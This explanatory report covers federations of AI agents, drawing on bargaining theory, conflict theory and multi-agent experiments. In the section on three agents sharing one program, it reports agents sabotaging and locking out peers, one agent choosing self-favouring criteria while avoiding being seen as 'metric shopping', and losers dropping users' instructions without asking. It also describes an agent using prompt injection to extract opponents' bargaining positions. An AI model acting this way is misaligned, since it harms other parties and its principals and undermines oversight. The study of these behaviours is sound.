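# Federations of AI agents: how they settle conflicts, what social patterns they form and what monitoring can detect

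## What is a federation of AI agents, and what does its arbiter do?

A federation of AI agents is a group of lasting AI systems that pursue separate goals, draw on the same resources and bring their disputes to a common arbiter. The subject belongs partly to economics, which has long studied how people and firms divide things they all want, and partly to computer science, where researchers now place groups of AI agents in shared environments and record how they behave. It matters in practice because organisations are deploying agents quickly. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect those agents to deal increasingly with agents from other organisations, including some whose owners they do not know.

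### Agents, memory and goals

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps. Developers build most current agents around a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text. Reid and colleagues describe a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and starts again. Software around the model, which they call the harness, turns the model's text into actions such as running a command, then feeds the results back as text. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent by their account because it lacks this loop, though a chess engine has one. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) reserve the term for more autonomous and goal-directed systems and admit that the border is not always clear.

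Reid and colleagues use words from human life, like "plan", "negotiate" and "collude", only to describe patterns of behaviour. An agent "plans" in this sense when it produces outputs that people would associate with planning in a human. "Goal" can similarly mean just the outcome towards which instructions and training steer an agent's actions.

A persistent agent keeps memory and identity from one session to the next. A language model can't do this by itself because it works only on the text in its context window, which holds a limited amount at a time. Persistence therefore depends on stored files that the harness loads back into that window.

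AI Village is a good practical example of this. AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks AI capabilities, started it with four agents that ran for two hours a day, and it has grown to 27 agents that run for eight. *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, by Kozobarich, is an outside observer's account of it. Each agent has its own virtual computer, and they communicate through a group chat, email and shared documents. At the start of a session, the software gives each agent a prompt containing its identity, its tools, the current goal, recent chat and its memory file. The agent then takes one action at a time, such as a click or a message. After 40 actions, it must decide what to add to the memory file. When the file grows too long, the agent writes a shorter version and continues from it.

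So only a summary persists. Kozobarich reports that conclusions tend to survive this compression while the doubts and reasoning behind them drop out. An agent with "B agreed to let me go first" in its memory file may have lost the condition that B attached, and an arbiter who relies on the two agents' recollections has no record of the agreement itself. An agent's identity can also be unclear. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a research post by the developer of the Claude models, points out that an operator can copy an agent or give it a new purpose at will. If someone copies an agent that has made a promise, it is not obvious which copy owes what.

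Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, treat agents as having separate goals if each can keep pursuing its own objective when that brings it into conflict with other agents or with the system around it. Many groups of agents only appear to meet this test. In a programming team that the paper discusses, a planner, an executor and a reviewer do different jobs, but all work to produce one piece of software, and none has an interest of its own to set against the others. Traders in a market do have separate goals, even if they all seek profit, because each pursues its own profit when this hurts the rest.

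### What "federation" means elsewhere

The word "federation" has no settled technical meaning. Long before anyone built agents from language models, *A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms* (Horling and Lesser, 2005) listed federations as one of nine ways to organise software agents, alongside hierarchies, teams and markets. *Federation of Agents* (Giusti, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a system that finds suitable agents for a task and coordinates them as they work. The paper distinguishes this from federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays with its various owners.

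Reid and colleagues come closer to the opening definition with "federated governance", their term for several organisations placing agents in a shared environment under agreed rules, so that no organisation can control the whole. They contrast this with systems that one organisation governs alone, and with the open internet, which has no central authority. Unlike theirs, the opening definition requires persistent agents and an arbiter. It also allows one company to run a federation by itself, provided that its agents have goals that can conflict.

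### The arbiter and its neighbours

For example, two persistent agents, A and B, might share 100 units of computing time a day. A looks for faults in a company's software, and B forecasts the company's sales. Each needs time for its own task and gains nothing from the other's success. If A asks for 70 units one day and B asks for 60, they can reach an agreement themselves or appeal to an arbiter.

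An arbiter rules on disputes between agents, and the agents should accept its rulings. It may be a program that applies a fixed rule, a model that reads both agents' arguments, or a person. Suppose it awards 55 units of computing time to agent A and 45 to agent B. If the arbiter also controls the scheduler, the program that hands out computing time, A gets 55 units whatever it does next. Otherwise, the ruling takes effect only if A complies and stops at 55.

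An orchestrator assigns work to serve a purpose above the individual tasks, whereas an arbiter takes the agents' conflicting goals as given and rules between them. An orchestrator would therefore decide whether the company needs fault-finding or forecasts more urgently today. The CERN system has an orchestrator that collects proposals from several agents for breaking up a task, merges them into one plan, and scores each agent for each piece of work. The score is a product of four terms: the match between the agent's skills and the work, a permission check that equals 1 or 0, the fit of the agent's resources, and the fit between the written specifications of the agent and of the work. An agent that fails the permission check therefore scores zero. The orchestrator then chooses the assignment with the highest expected performance. This procedure does not settle disputes between two agents that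 claim the same thing for themselves. Anthropic set up a simpler orchestrator in one experiment by naming one agent the CEO and telling the other agents to take assignments from it.

A mediator proposes a settlement, or acts for agents that delegate a decision to it, but cannot impose a ruling on others. It could suggest the same 55 and 45, and A could refuse. An agent's title is a poor guide to its powers. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town where "conflict mediator" is one of ten roles that an agent can receive. The role affects how the agent describes its function but gives it no authority over anyone.

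A monitor observes agents and raises alarms. It might tell the operator that A asks for 70 units every day and uses 40, but it doesn't decide who gets what. One system can fill several of these roles, but it may then have to judge its own decisions, as when an orchestrator hears a complaint about an assignment it made. Agents that meet in markets today mostly lack recourse and have, in Anthropic's words, "no court to appeal to".

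### Mixed motives and repeated play

A and B have mixed motives, meaning their interests partly overlap and partly clash. Both lose if their competing requests jam the machine, but each still wants the larger share. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, represents such a situation as a table. Let "cooperate" mean asking only for the time a task needs, and "defect" mean taking as much as possible. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

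| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A gets more by defecting in both cases, and the same holds for B, so two agents that each maximise their own payoff get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, a combination of choices from which neither agent gains by changing its own choice alone. This game is the prisoner's dilemma. Other games have several equilibria, and the difficulty is then for the agents to settle on the same one.

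When the game is repeated, an agent can respond tomorrow to what the other does today. Suppose that after each day the game continues with probability d, and that each agent cooperates until the other defects and then defects for ever. Steady cooperation gives each agent an expected total of 3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d). An agent that defects today gets 5 now and 1 on each later day, for an expected total of 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperation is at least as good when d is one half or more. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so a long future makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If both agents know which day is the last, the argument for cooperation fails, because neither has a reason to cooperate on the last day, hence none on the day before, and so on back to the start.

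All of this requires memory, because an agent that forgets what others did yesterday cannot reward or punish them for it. For such an agent, each day is a separate game. This is why the definition of a federation includes persistence.

An arbiter can also change the payoffs. Suppose it catches defectors with probability p and fines them f points. Defecting against a cooperative partner then brings 5 − pf on average, which is less than the 3 points for cooperating once pf is above 2. If the arbiter catches every defector, a fine of 3 is enough, but if it catches only half of them, the fine must exceed 4. Detection is the weak point, because an agent that needs 70 units and one that needs only 40 can both ask for 70. An arbiter that cannot tell them apart will fine honest agents or let greedy ones go.

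### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of such systems by the agents' goals and by whether their cooperation is desirable.

Miscoordination is a failure to work together by agents with compatible goals. A and B would miscoordinate if each waited for the other to finish, leaving the machine idle. Similarly, drivers are safe if they all keep left or all keep right, but a mixture causes crashes that none of them wanted. Hammond and colleagues tested a version of this with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older language model. They trained one copy to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and the other to pull over to the left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained copies. The researchers created the clash deliberately, so the result shows how much damage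 incompatible habits can do, but not how often they arise.

Conflict is harmful competition between agents that cannot all reach their goals in full. Hammond and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later, leaving other diners nowhere to eat. Their formal definition covers any outcome among agents with mixed motives that could be better for one agent without being worse for another. Mutual defection in the payoff table above qualifies because 3, 3 is better for both agents. The outcome 5, 0 does not, because any change that helps the loser makes the winner worse off. The definition therefore covers waste but not unfairness, and an arbiter that prevented all conflict in this sense might still leave B with nothing.

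Collusion is cooperation between agents against the interests of those they serve or of the wider system. A familiar example is firms agreeing to keep prices high at their customers' expense. Hammond and colleagues note that collusion has no universal definition, though most accounts include secrecy and harm to a third party. A and B would collude if they jointly exaggerated their needs to make the company buy more computing time. No dispute would then reach the arbiter, which is one reason a federation also needs a monitor.

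Hammond and colleagues expect more capable models to help with miscoordination, because such models communicate better and reason better about one another. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, where the agents' objectives are at odds with the desired outcome and greater ability may make things worse. They also name seven risk factors that can contribute to these failures: information asymmetries (one agent knows what another does not), network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (a group acquires goals or abilities that no member has), and weaknesses in multi-agent security.

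### The closest existing cases

No well-documented system has every feature of a federation, but five projects come close. Anthropic had 45 agents search for software vulnerabilities using a common forum. Emergence World is the simulated town of Akkil and colleagues. Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. AI Village is the long-running project that Kozobarich followed. IKHOS is a proposed experiment with four agents, each from a different developer.

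| Case | Lasting memory | Separate goals | Shared resources | Arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45-agent forum | Within one long run | No: identical instructions | A forum and 15 software projects; own machines | Yes, but only on whether a finding is new and valid |
| Emergence World | Yes: event record, diaries, notes on relationships | In part: different roles | Yes: a town, with energy and computing credits | None described; agents vote |
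| Moltbook | Hard to judge from outside | Unclear | The site itself | None described |
| AI Village | Yes: a memory file for each agent | Mostly a common goal; at times self-chosen ones | Chat and documents; own computers | None described; human administrators step in |
| IKHOS (proposed) | Yes: searchable memory | None assigned | Yes: a pool of "attention" that can run out | Yes: a separate model rules on conflicts |

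The agents in the forum have no separate goals, and its arbiter judged findings rather than what any agent should receive. In Emergence World the agents have memories and something scarce to lose, but no standing judge, and a role such as "engineer" gives an agent a purpose but little to defend against the others. Moltbook has the large number of agents that the other cases lack, but Lee and colleagues could not establish from public traces how far agents choose what to post and how far their users prompt them, or whether the agents have stable goals at all.

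AI Village comes closest to persistence, and its agents have the least to fight over. They usually spend one to three weeks on a common goal, such as reducing global poverty, and choose individual goals only every few weeks. Even when their goals differ, each agent works on its own computer. An administrator may explain or correct a problem when something goes wrong, but nobody has given the agents a procedure for bringing claims against one another.

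IKHOS is the closest match in design. Its designer has been running trial versions since April 2026 but gives the agents no task, so any goals they defend would have to develop during the run. The evidence on agents that start with opposed goals and a fixed amount to divide comes from shorter experiments and bargaining theory.

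## How do agents divide what they share?

Economists begin a bargaining problem with the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if the talks fail. Take A and B again, the two agents that share 100 units of computing time a day. Suppose that without a deal A can secure 20 units and B can secure 40, while the remaining 40 go to waste. Neither will accept less than that, so any deal that uses all 100 units has to give A between 20 and 60. Within that range, A can gain units only by taking them from B.

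### The Nash solution

The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that the parties should choose the split that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point. If A gets x units, it gains x − 20. B gets 100 − x units and gains 60 − x. The product is therefore

(x − 20)(60 − x),

which is zero at x = 20 and at x = 60 and highest halfway between them, at x = 40. A gets 40 units and B gets 60, so each gains 20 over its fallback.

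Nash proved that this rule is the only one that meets four conditions, or axioms. The first is that no other available split would help one agent without hurting the other. The second is that agents in identical positions get equal amounts. The third is that the scale an agent uses for its values doesn't affect the outcome, so A can't gain by doubling all its numbers. This is useful for AI agents, whose scores have no common unit. The fourth is that removing options the agents would not have chosen doesn't change their choice.

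Economists have argued most about the fourth condition. Suppose the company forbids A to take more than 50 units. The Nash split stays at 40 and 60 because it is still available. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rival rule in 1975, which sets the agents' gains in proportion to the most each could gain. The cap cuts A's highest possible gain from 40 to 30 while B's stays at 40, so under their rule A's share drops from 40 units to about 37. Choosing between the two rules means deciding whether a limit that A had not reached should reduce its share.

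Under the Nash solution, an agent with a better fallback gets a larger share. If A finds a way to secure 30 units alone, the product becomes (x − 30)(60 − x) and A's share rises from 40 to 45. A gets the same 5 extra units if B's fallback falls from 40 to 30. An agent can gain by improving its own fallback or damaging the other's, even if the talks never fail. If an arbiter will decide when talks fail, each agent's fallback is the ruling it expects.

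These calculations assume that every unit is equally valuable. If units beyond the 35th are worthless to A, the Nash solution gives A 35 and B 65.

### Bargaining by concession

Nash's solution picks a split but doesn't describe how agents would negotiate one. In *Rules of Encounter* (1994), Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin gave software agents a procedure for negotiating. In their monotonic concession protocol, both agents propose a split at the same time. They have a deal if either agent is offered at least as much as it asked for. Otherwise, each agent either repeats its proposal in the next round or concedes by offering the other more. Neither can take back a concession. If both repeat their proposals in the same round, the negotiation ends and each gets its fallback.

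The protocol doesn't settle who should concede. For this, Rosenschein and Zlotkin turned to a strategy that the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen had published in 1930. Each agent calculates its willingness to risk a breakdown:

risk = (gain from its own proposal − gain from the other's proposal) ÷ gain from its own proposal

An agent with a low score has a lot to lose from a breakdown and little to lose from giving in. It therefore concedes, by just enough to make the other agent's score the lower one. Suppose A is asking for 55 units and B for 70:

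| A asks for | B asks for | A's risk | B's risk | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 70 | 25/35 = 0.71 | 25/30 = 0.83 | A |
| 49 | 70 | 19/29 = 0.66 | 19/30 = 0.63 | B |
| 49 | 68 | 17/29 = 0.59 | 17/28 = 0.61 | A |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 41 | 60 | 1/21 = 0.048 | 1/20 = 0.050 | A |
| 40 | 60 | – | – | Deal |

The talks end at the Nash solution, as they do whenever both agents follow Zeuthen's strategy. But the agents need to know each other's fallbacks and values to calculate the scores. If A could convince B that A's fallback was 30 rather than 20, A would end up with 45.

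Delay can matter as much as fallbacks. In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein analysed talks in which two parties take turns making offers and whatever they are dividing loses value with each round. Suppose agents A and B are dividing the 40 units that a deal would save, and those units are worth 10 percent less to both of them after each round. The agent that proposes first gets about 21 units and the other gets 19. If the units are worth 20 percent less to A after each round but only 10 percent less to B, A gets about 14 even when it proposes first.

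### When agents hide their valuations

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that private valuations can make some waste unavoidable. The theorem covers one owner and one possible buyer of a single item. For example, agent B owns an hour of computing time that agent A might buy with credits. Each agent knows only what the hour is worth to itself. The two values are independent, and each can lie anywhere in a known range. The ranges overlap, so nobody knows in advance whether a sale makes sense. Both agents care only about their expected profit.

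Under these conditions, no procedure can ensure that A gets the hour whenever A values it more than B does, unless an agent would do better by lying, an agent expects to lose by taking part, or an outsider puts in money. B gains by overstating what the hour is worth and A gains by understating it, so they sometimes miss a sale that would have helped both. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculated that if each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 credits, even the best procedure produces a sale only when A's value exceeds B's by at least 25. B would therefore keep an hour worth 60 credits to A and 45 to B.

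More skilful agents can't solve this problem by bargaining better, but an operator can change the conditions. It could subsidise trades or avoid giving the whole item to one side at the start, since Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that an efficient procedure exists when the parties begin with sufficiently equal shares. A language-model agent's valuation also may not be private. If someone has written it into the agent's prompt, the operator can read it there, and a clever opponent may be able to extract it.

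### Do stronger models get better terms?

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real goods. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they would sell and what they wanted to buy, and each employee then received an agent with $100 to spend. The agents advertised and haggled in a Slack channel, and their owners could not step in. Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The deals were real in one of the all-Opus runs, where agents made 186 of them, worth just over $4,000.

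In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. Opus also got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic assigned the models at random, so the model probably caused much of the gap. But the price estimates cover only completed sales, and Anthropic warns that they may be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

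The owners barely noticed the difference, rating the fairness of Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06, where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. An operator who waits for complaints may therefore not find out that one agent in a federation keeps losing to a stronger one.

Anthropic found no significant benefit from telling an agent to bargain aggressively, but with only 69 participants it could easily have missed a modest effect. Instructions did matter in a much larger contest, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). In that contest, 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents, and every agent faced every other, for about 120,000 negotiations in all. One scenario was a dispute over the price of a chair. The other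 two, a lease and a job offer, involved several issues, so both sides could gain by conceding what mattered less to them. Every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so the contest compares prompts and can't show whether a stronger model would win.

Agents with warm prompts, which stressed friendliness and understanding of the other side, reached more deals but got less out of them. They still earned more overall in the lease and job scenarios because fewer of their talks failed. Agents with dominant prompts got better terms in their deals but created less combined value for the two sides. The participants chose their own styles, so some other feature of the warm prompts may explain part of the difference.

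### First offers and private limits

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, where customers' agents look for restaurants or contractors and businesses' agents send them offers. All the models strongly favoured the first offer to arrive and rarely chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. The weakest preference was GPT-4.1's in the contractor market, where it chose the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13 percent.

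This does not harm a customer if the later offers are no better, but another test in the same market suggests that it often does. When customers' agents received 100 search results instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that long lists lead agents to contact more unsuitable businesses and accept their poor offers, which arrive early. These models are now at least a year old, and newer ones may be more likely to wait for later offers. Either way, a federation could remove the reward for speed by opening all offers together, as the concession protocol does.

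Agents can also give away information that a careful negotiator would guard. In Vaccaro and colleagues' contest, the agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, which is text that another model treats as instructions, to make opponents reveal their bargaining positions. Whenever an opponent later proposed worse terms than it had disclosed, the agent asked how it was supposed to do that. Opponents rated their encounters with this agent in the lowest 4 percent of the contest.

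The prompt with the best all-round record told the agent to prepare for talks by working out its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities, and included safeguards to keep this reasoning from opponents. The agent reached a deal in 81 percent of its negotiations, and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for how opponents felt afterwards.

In *Project Deal*, one agent announced in its opening post that it could spend up to $100 on a bike. The seller asked for about $75 and they settled on $65, so the disclosure did no obvious harm. Neither this exchange nor the injection attack shows how often agents reveal a price limit when nobody is trying to extract it.

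### Leaving the division to a procedure

Instead of negotiating, agents can submit ranked lists to a central procedure that computes a result. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared such procedures with free negotiation. Each market had five applicants and five places, such as job seekers and companies, and no money changed hands. The researchers ran 100 trials for every combination of procedure, preferences, setting and model, using GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

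In one of the procedures, deferred acceptance, every applicant first applies to its favourite company. Each company provisionally keeps the applicant it ranks highest and rejects the others, who apply to the next company on their lists. If a company later receives an application from someone it ranks higher, it drops the applicant it holds. The process ends when companies stop rejecting applicants. If everyone reports their preferences honestly, the result is stable, meaning that no applicant and company would both prefer each other to the match they have. An applicant can't get a better place by lying about its preferences.

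Deferred acceptance gave a stable result in at least 86 percent of trials in every combination. When agents instead talked in random pairs for up to 30 rounds, the best combination reached only 60 percent. Results were stable more often when agents could choose whom to approach, and almost always stable in a few combinations, but this depended heavily on the preferences. An even simpler procedure, in which applicants pick from the remaining places in random order, was the most efficient. In at least 99 percent of trials, no applicant could have done better without another doing worse. With randomly paired talks, this was never true in more than 46 percent of trials.

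The agents were also more honest than people under deferred acceptance. They submitted their true rankings 95 percent of the time, compared with about 55 percent for human subjects in an earlier experiment with the same preferences. But their honesty depended on the rules. They often lied under the Boston mechanism, where a company's first acceptance is final and a false list can help, and their lies frequently got them a better place.

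The result may also have depended on the agents' training. Some agents named the procedure and its best strategy in their reasoning although the prompt mentioned neither, which suggests they had learned about it from published texts. A rule that a company devised itself would not have this advantage. Every agent knew the others' preferences, so the experiment doesn't test the case that Myerson and Satterthwaite studied, in which valuations are hidden.

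Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* is the organisers' account of a trial in which AI personas divided a real common fund. The participants in a month-long village in California had 239 persistent agents between them. Some participants also created personas called Sims, each with its own values, to judge proposals for spending $10,000. In each of ten rounds, every participating Sim estimated how much extra value a project would bring at different funding levels, and an optimiser combined these estimates to allocate $1,000. The money went to projects such as a sauna and filament for 3D printers.

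The Sims never bargained with one another, and their owners did not confirm the final allocation before it was recorded. One owner said their Sim had voted much as they would have. A procedure like this relies on honest estimates, because a Sim that exaggerated the value of its favourite project could get more money for it.

### What repeated dealings would change

Most of these results come from one-off bargains between strangers. The agents in the negotiation contest met each opponent once per scenario, with no shared history. Agents in the simulated market did not learn from earlier purchases, and each matching trial started afresh. *Project Deal* also ran for only one week, but its agents represented colleagues, and one participant asked for gentle bargaining because he wanted his coworkers to think he was nice.

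The village's agents did persist, and they held 11,593 negotiations over which of their owners should meet. Of these, 82 percent ended within two exchanges. But when two agents divide computing time, one's gain is the other's loss, which isn't true of introductions, so the figure is weak evidence of how agents that persist would split a fixed amount.

Repeated dealings would probably make exploitation less attractive, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because B could remember which agent had tricked it into revealing its limit and refuse to deal with that agent again. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that warmth might be more useful in such relationships, though they did not test this. Agents that keep dealing with each other could also take turns. If A needs 80 units before a software release and B needs 80 at the end of the month, each can give way on the other's busy day, and both do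 better than under a fixed daily split. Remembering past dealings could also help sellers keep their prices high together.

Repetition can also reduce the loss from hidden valuations. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that, under certain conditions, this loss shrinks towards zero as more similar decisions are linked. Suppose everyone knows that A needs 70 units on about ten days a month and only 40 on the rest, but only A knows which days those are. The operator can let A request 70 units on ten days each month. If A uses one of these requests on a quiet day, it will be short of one on a busy day, so it has a reason to be honest even though nobody can check its needs. This works only if the operator knows roughly how often busy days occur.

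Repetition also has less helpful effects. If A accepts 40 units today, B may conclude that A doesn't need much and ask for more tomorrow, so A has a reason to hold out even when 40 would be enough. Fallbacks also become more valuable. If A could secure 10 more units alone, it would gain 5 units in a single Nash bargain, but 5 units every day if the agents bargain daily. A may then benefit from spending a week building up its fallback or weakening B's.

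## What happens when agents' goals clash?

Both sides usually lose something by fighting, so there should be a deal that both prefer. Suppose agents A and B could each try to seize the scheduler and take all 100 units of computing time. Each has an even chance of winning, and each loses the equivalent of 10 units in the struggle. Each can expect 50 − 10 = 40 units from a fight, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than 40.

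The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why states go to war when such deals exist. According to *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, he concluded that rational states fight mainly because they hide what they know about their own strength and resolve, or can't bind themselves to an agreement. He found a third explanation, that some goods can't be divided, weaker. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) draws on international relations and game theory to set out a research agenda for preventing conflict between advanced AI systems.

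### Why rational agents fail to settle

Suppose A has found a better way to seize the scheduler and would win a fight 80 percent of the time. A now expects 80 − 10 = 70 units from fighting. But B still thinks the odds are even, so it won't let A have more than 60. A could tell B about its advantage, but a weak agent would make the same claim. Proving the advantage might also show B how to defend itself.

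B may be right to take the risk even if it suspects that A is strong. Suppose B can make one final offer and believes that A is strong with probability q. An offer of 70 units satisfies A in either case and leaves B with 30. An offer of 40 satisfies A only if it is weak. B then keeps 60 units if A is weak and gets a fight worth 20 − 10 = 10 units if A is strong, for an average of 60 − 50q. This is more than 30 whenever q is below 0.6. If q is 0.5, for example, B should make the low offer, and the two will fight whenever A is strong.

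In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects information failures to be especially likely between AI systems and people because AI capabilities are hard to measure, AI systems are hard to interpret, and people and AI systems analyse information differently. Agents that run on the same model should differ less in how they analyse information, but they may still misjudge what another agent can do with its particular tools and permissions.

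Talks can also fail when both agents have all the relevant information. Suppose the operator will give A control of the scheduler next week, and B still has an even chance of locking A out today. A offers to keep splitting the time equally. Both would gain from this deal, but nothing will make A honor it once A controls the scheduler. If B expects to get almost nothing next week, it does better by trying to lock A out today. Software agents may have ways around this problem that states lack, such as letting others inspect how they make decisions. But Hammond and colleagues note that many results in this area are still theoretical.

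Some goods are hard to divide. If A has instructions to rewrite a program in one language and B in another, doing half each satisfies neither. Fearon gave this cause of conflict less weight because the parties can still draw lots, or one can give way in return for something else. But a draw only helps if the loser accepts the result, so the same commitment problem remains when the loser can still overwrite the winner's work.

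### Three agents and one program

Anthropic tested this case in August 2026, after seeing similar behaviour in real use. In each run, three copies of one Claude model worked from separate virtual machines. A fourth machine held the Python backend of an application (the part that users don't see). Each agent had instructions to move the backend to a different language from the other two, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic observed each run for four hours and did 120 runs per model.

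Agents on every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, when the others were only following conflicting instructions. They disguised their own programs to protect them, disrupted other agents' programs, and in many runs cut off another agent's access to the machine. The fights started because each agent saw its work disappear and guessed wrongly at the reason. This is a simpler failure than the ones Fearon described, because it does not require any agent to bluff or break a promise.

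Anthropic counted a run as settled by force if an agent locked out the others, by passivity if all but one agent refused to continue, and by truce if all three agreed on a solution, such as standing down. The remaining runs never settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of its 120 runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

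Agents stopped fighting when they recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. In many of these runs, they left apologies in text files or in the notes attached to code changes. They also removed their sabotage, explained the conflict and asked for a person to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had "behaved badly".

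Mythos 5's truce rate measures only how its runs ended, so a run counted as a truce may have involved conflict earlier on. Anthropic found that Mythos-class models often locked out the other agents before seeking a settlement. In some runs, one agent won by force, then undid its victory and agreed to a truce. If this happened in a company, the lockout would do damage before the agents reached a truce.

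In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to compare how well the application performed in each language. The agent instructed to use Rust reasoned that Rust would probably win, and called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". It looked for measures that would favour Rust but seem neutral enough for the others to accept, and reminded itself "not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents accepted the contest, lost, and gave up the program.

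The contest settled which agent got a good that could not be divided, and the losers kept their word although they could have resumed the fight. But the agent that influenced the criteria had a much better chance of winning than the one in three that a fair draw would have given each agent. The losers also abandoned their users' instructions without asking the users. An operator could reduce the unfairness by having an arbiter choose the criteria. The operator would also have to decide which concessions an agent may make without permission.

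Anthropic suspects that agents need two skills to settle conflicts between their goals. They need the habit of considering what others want and how they will react, and the judgement to stop and defer to a person when instructions are ambiguous. Anthropic attributes the worst behaviour of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to repeated failures to consider other agents' goals.

In theory, copies of one model have a further reason not to fight. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument that an agent facing a near-copy of itself should expect the copy to make the same choice. Its own cooperation is then evidence that the copy will cooperate too, even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. The copies in Anthropic's experiment fought anyway, perhaps because they didn't realise how similar their rivals were.

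The experiment resembles a federation in that its agents had incompatible goals and a shared resource, but they had not interacted before and had no arbiter. Lasting memory could help if an agent remembered that a rival had turned out to be reasonable. It could also prolong the conflict if an agent's memory file were shortened to "C destroyed my work" without the reason.

### Avoiding conflict by working apart

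Agents can also avoid clashes by staying out of one another's way. Anthropic saw this when it directed swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game for web browsers. The agents shared a goal, so their failures count as miscoordination, but they depended on one another's code. Each agent had its own machine and access to a forum and a shared code repository, and each swarm worked for 12 hours.

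Anthropic compared five models and three prompts. One prompt told the agents to form teams, another specified the teams, and the third made one agent CEO. The prompts made little difference. All the games were bad, with interfaces that were very hard to understand and a pace that didn't suit human players.

The models differed much more in how they worked together. Anthropic measured this by the share of pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) that the agents merged into the project, and by code sharing, which is how much an agent works on files that others also write. For example, suppose an agent wrote 80 of the 100 lines in one file and 20 of the 100 lines in another. Other agents wrote the remaining 20 percent of the first file and 80 percent of the second. Weighting these percentages by the fraction of the agent's own lines in each file gives a code sharing score of 0.8 ×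 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. An agent that shares no files scores 0.

Larger swarms merged a smaller share of their changes, and the drop was steepest with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In swarms of 80, agents on these two models opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, but completed few of them. They worked on the same files, often made conflicting changes, and then abandoned them.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes by working almost entirely separately. The typical agent wrote nearly everything in its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing. If Anthropic had measured only merged changes, all three models would have looked like good collaborators.

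Separating agents is a reasonable way to prevent disputes when they can divide the work, though they then gain less from one another's efforts. Separation doesn't help when agents must agree on one language for a single program, or when they all draw on the same limited supply.

### When there is not enough for everyone

A commons is a resource that a whole group can use and that overuse can destroy. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simulation called GovSim to test whether language-model agents can look after one. In its best-known version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch. The simulation then reveals every catch, and the agents can discuss what to do. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the stock collapses for good. A group succeeds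 if its stock lasts 12 months.

From a full lake of 100 tons, the agents can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons each, because the remaining 50 double back to 100. If each takes 12 tons, the remaining 40 grow back only to 80. Another catch of 60 leaves 20 tons, which grow to 40. In the third month, the fishery collapses because the agents try to take 60 tons again and only 40 are left.

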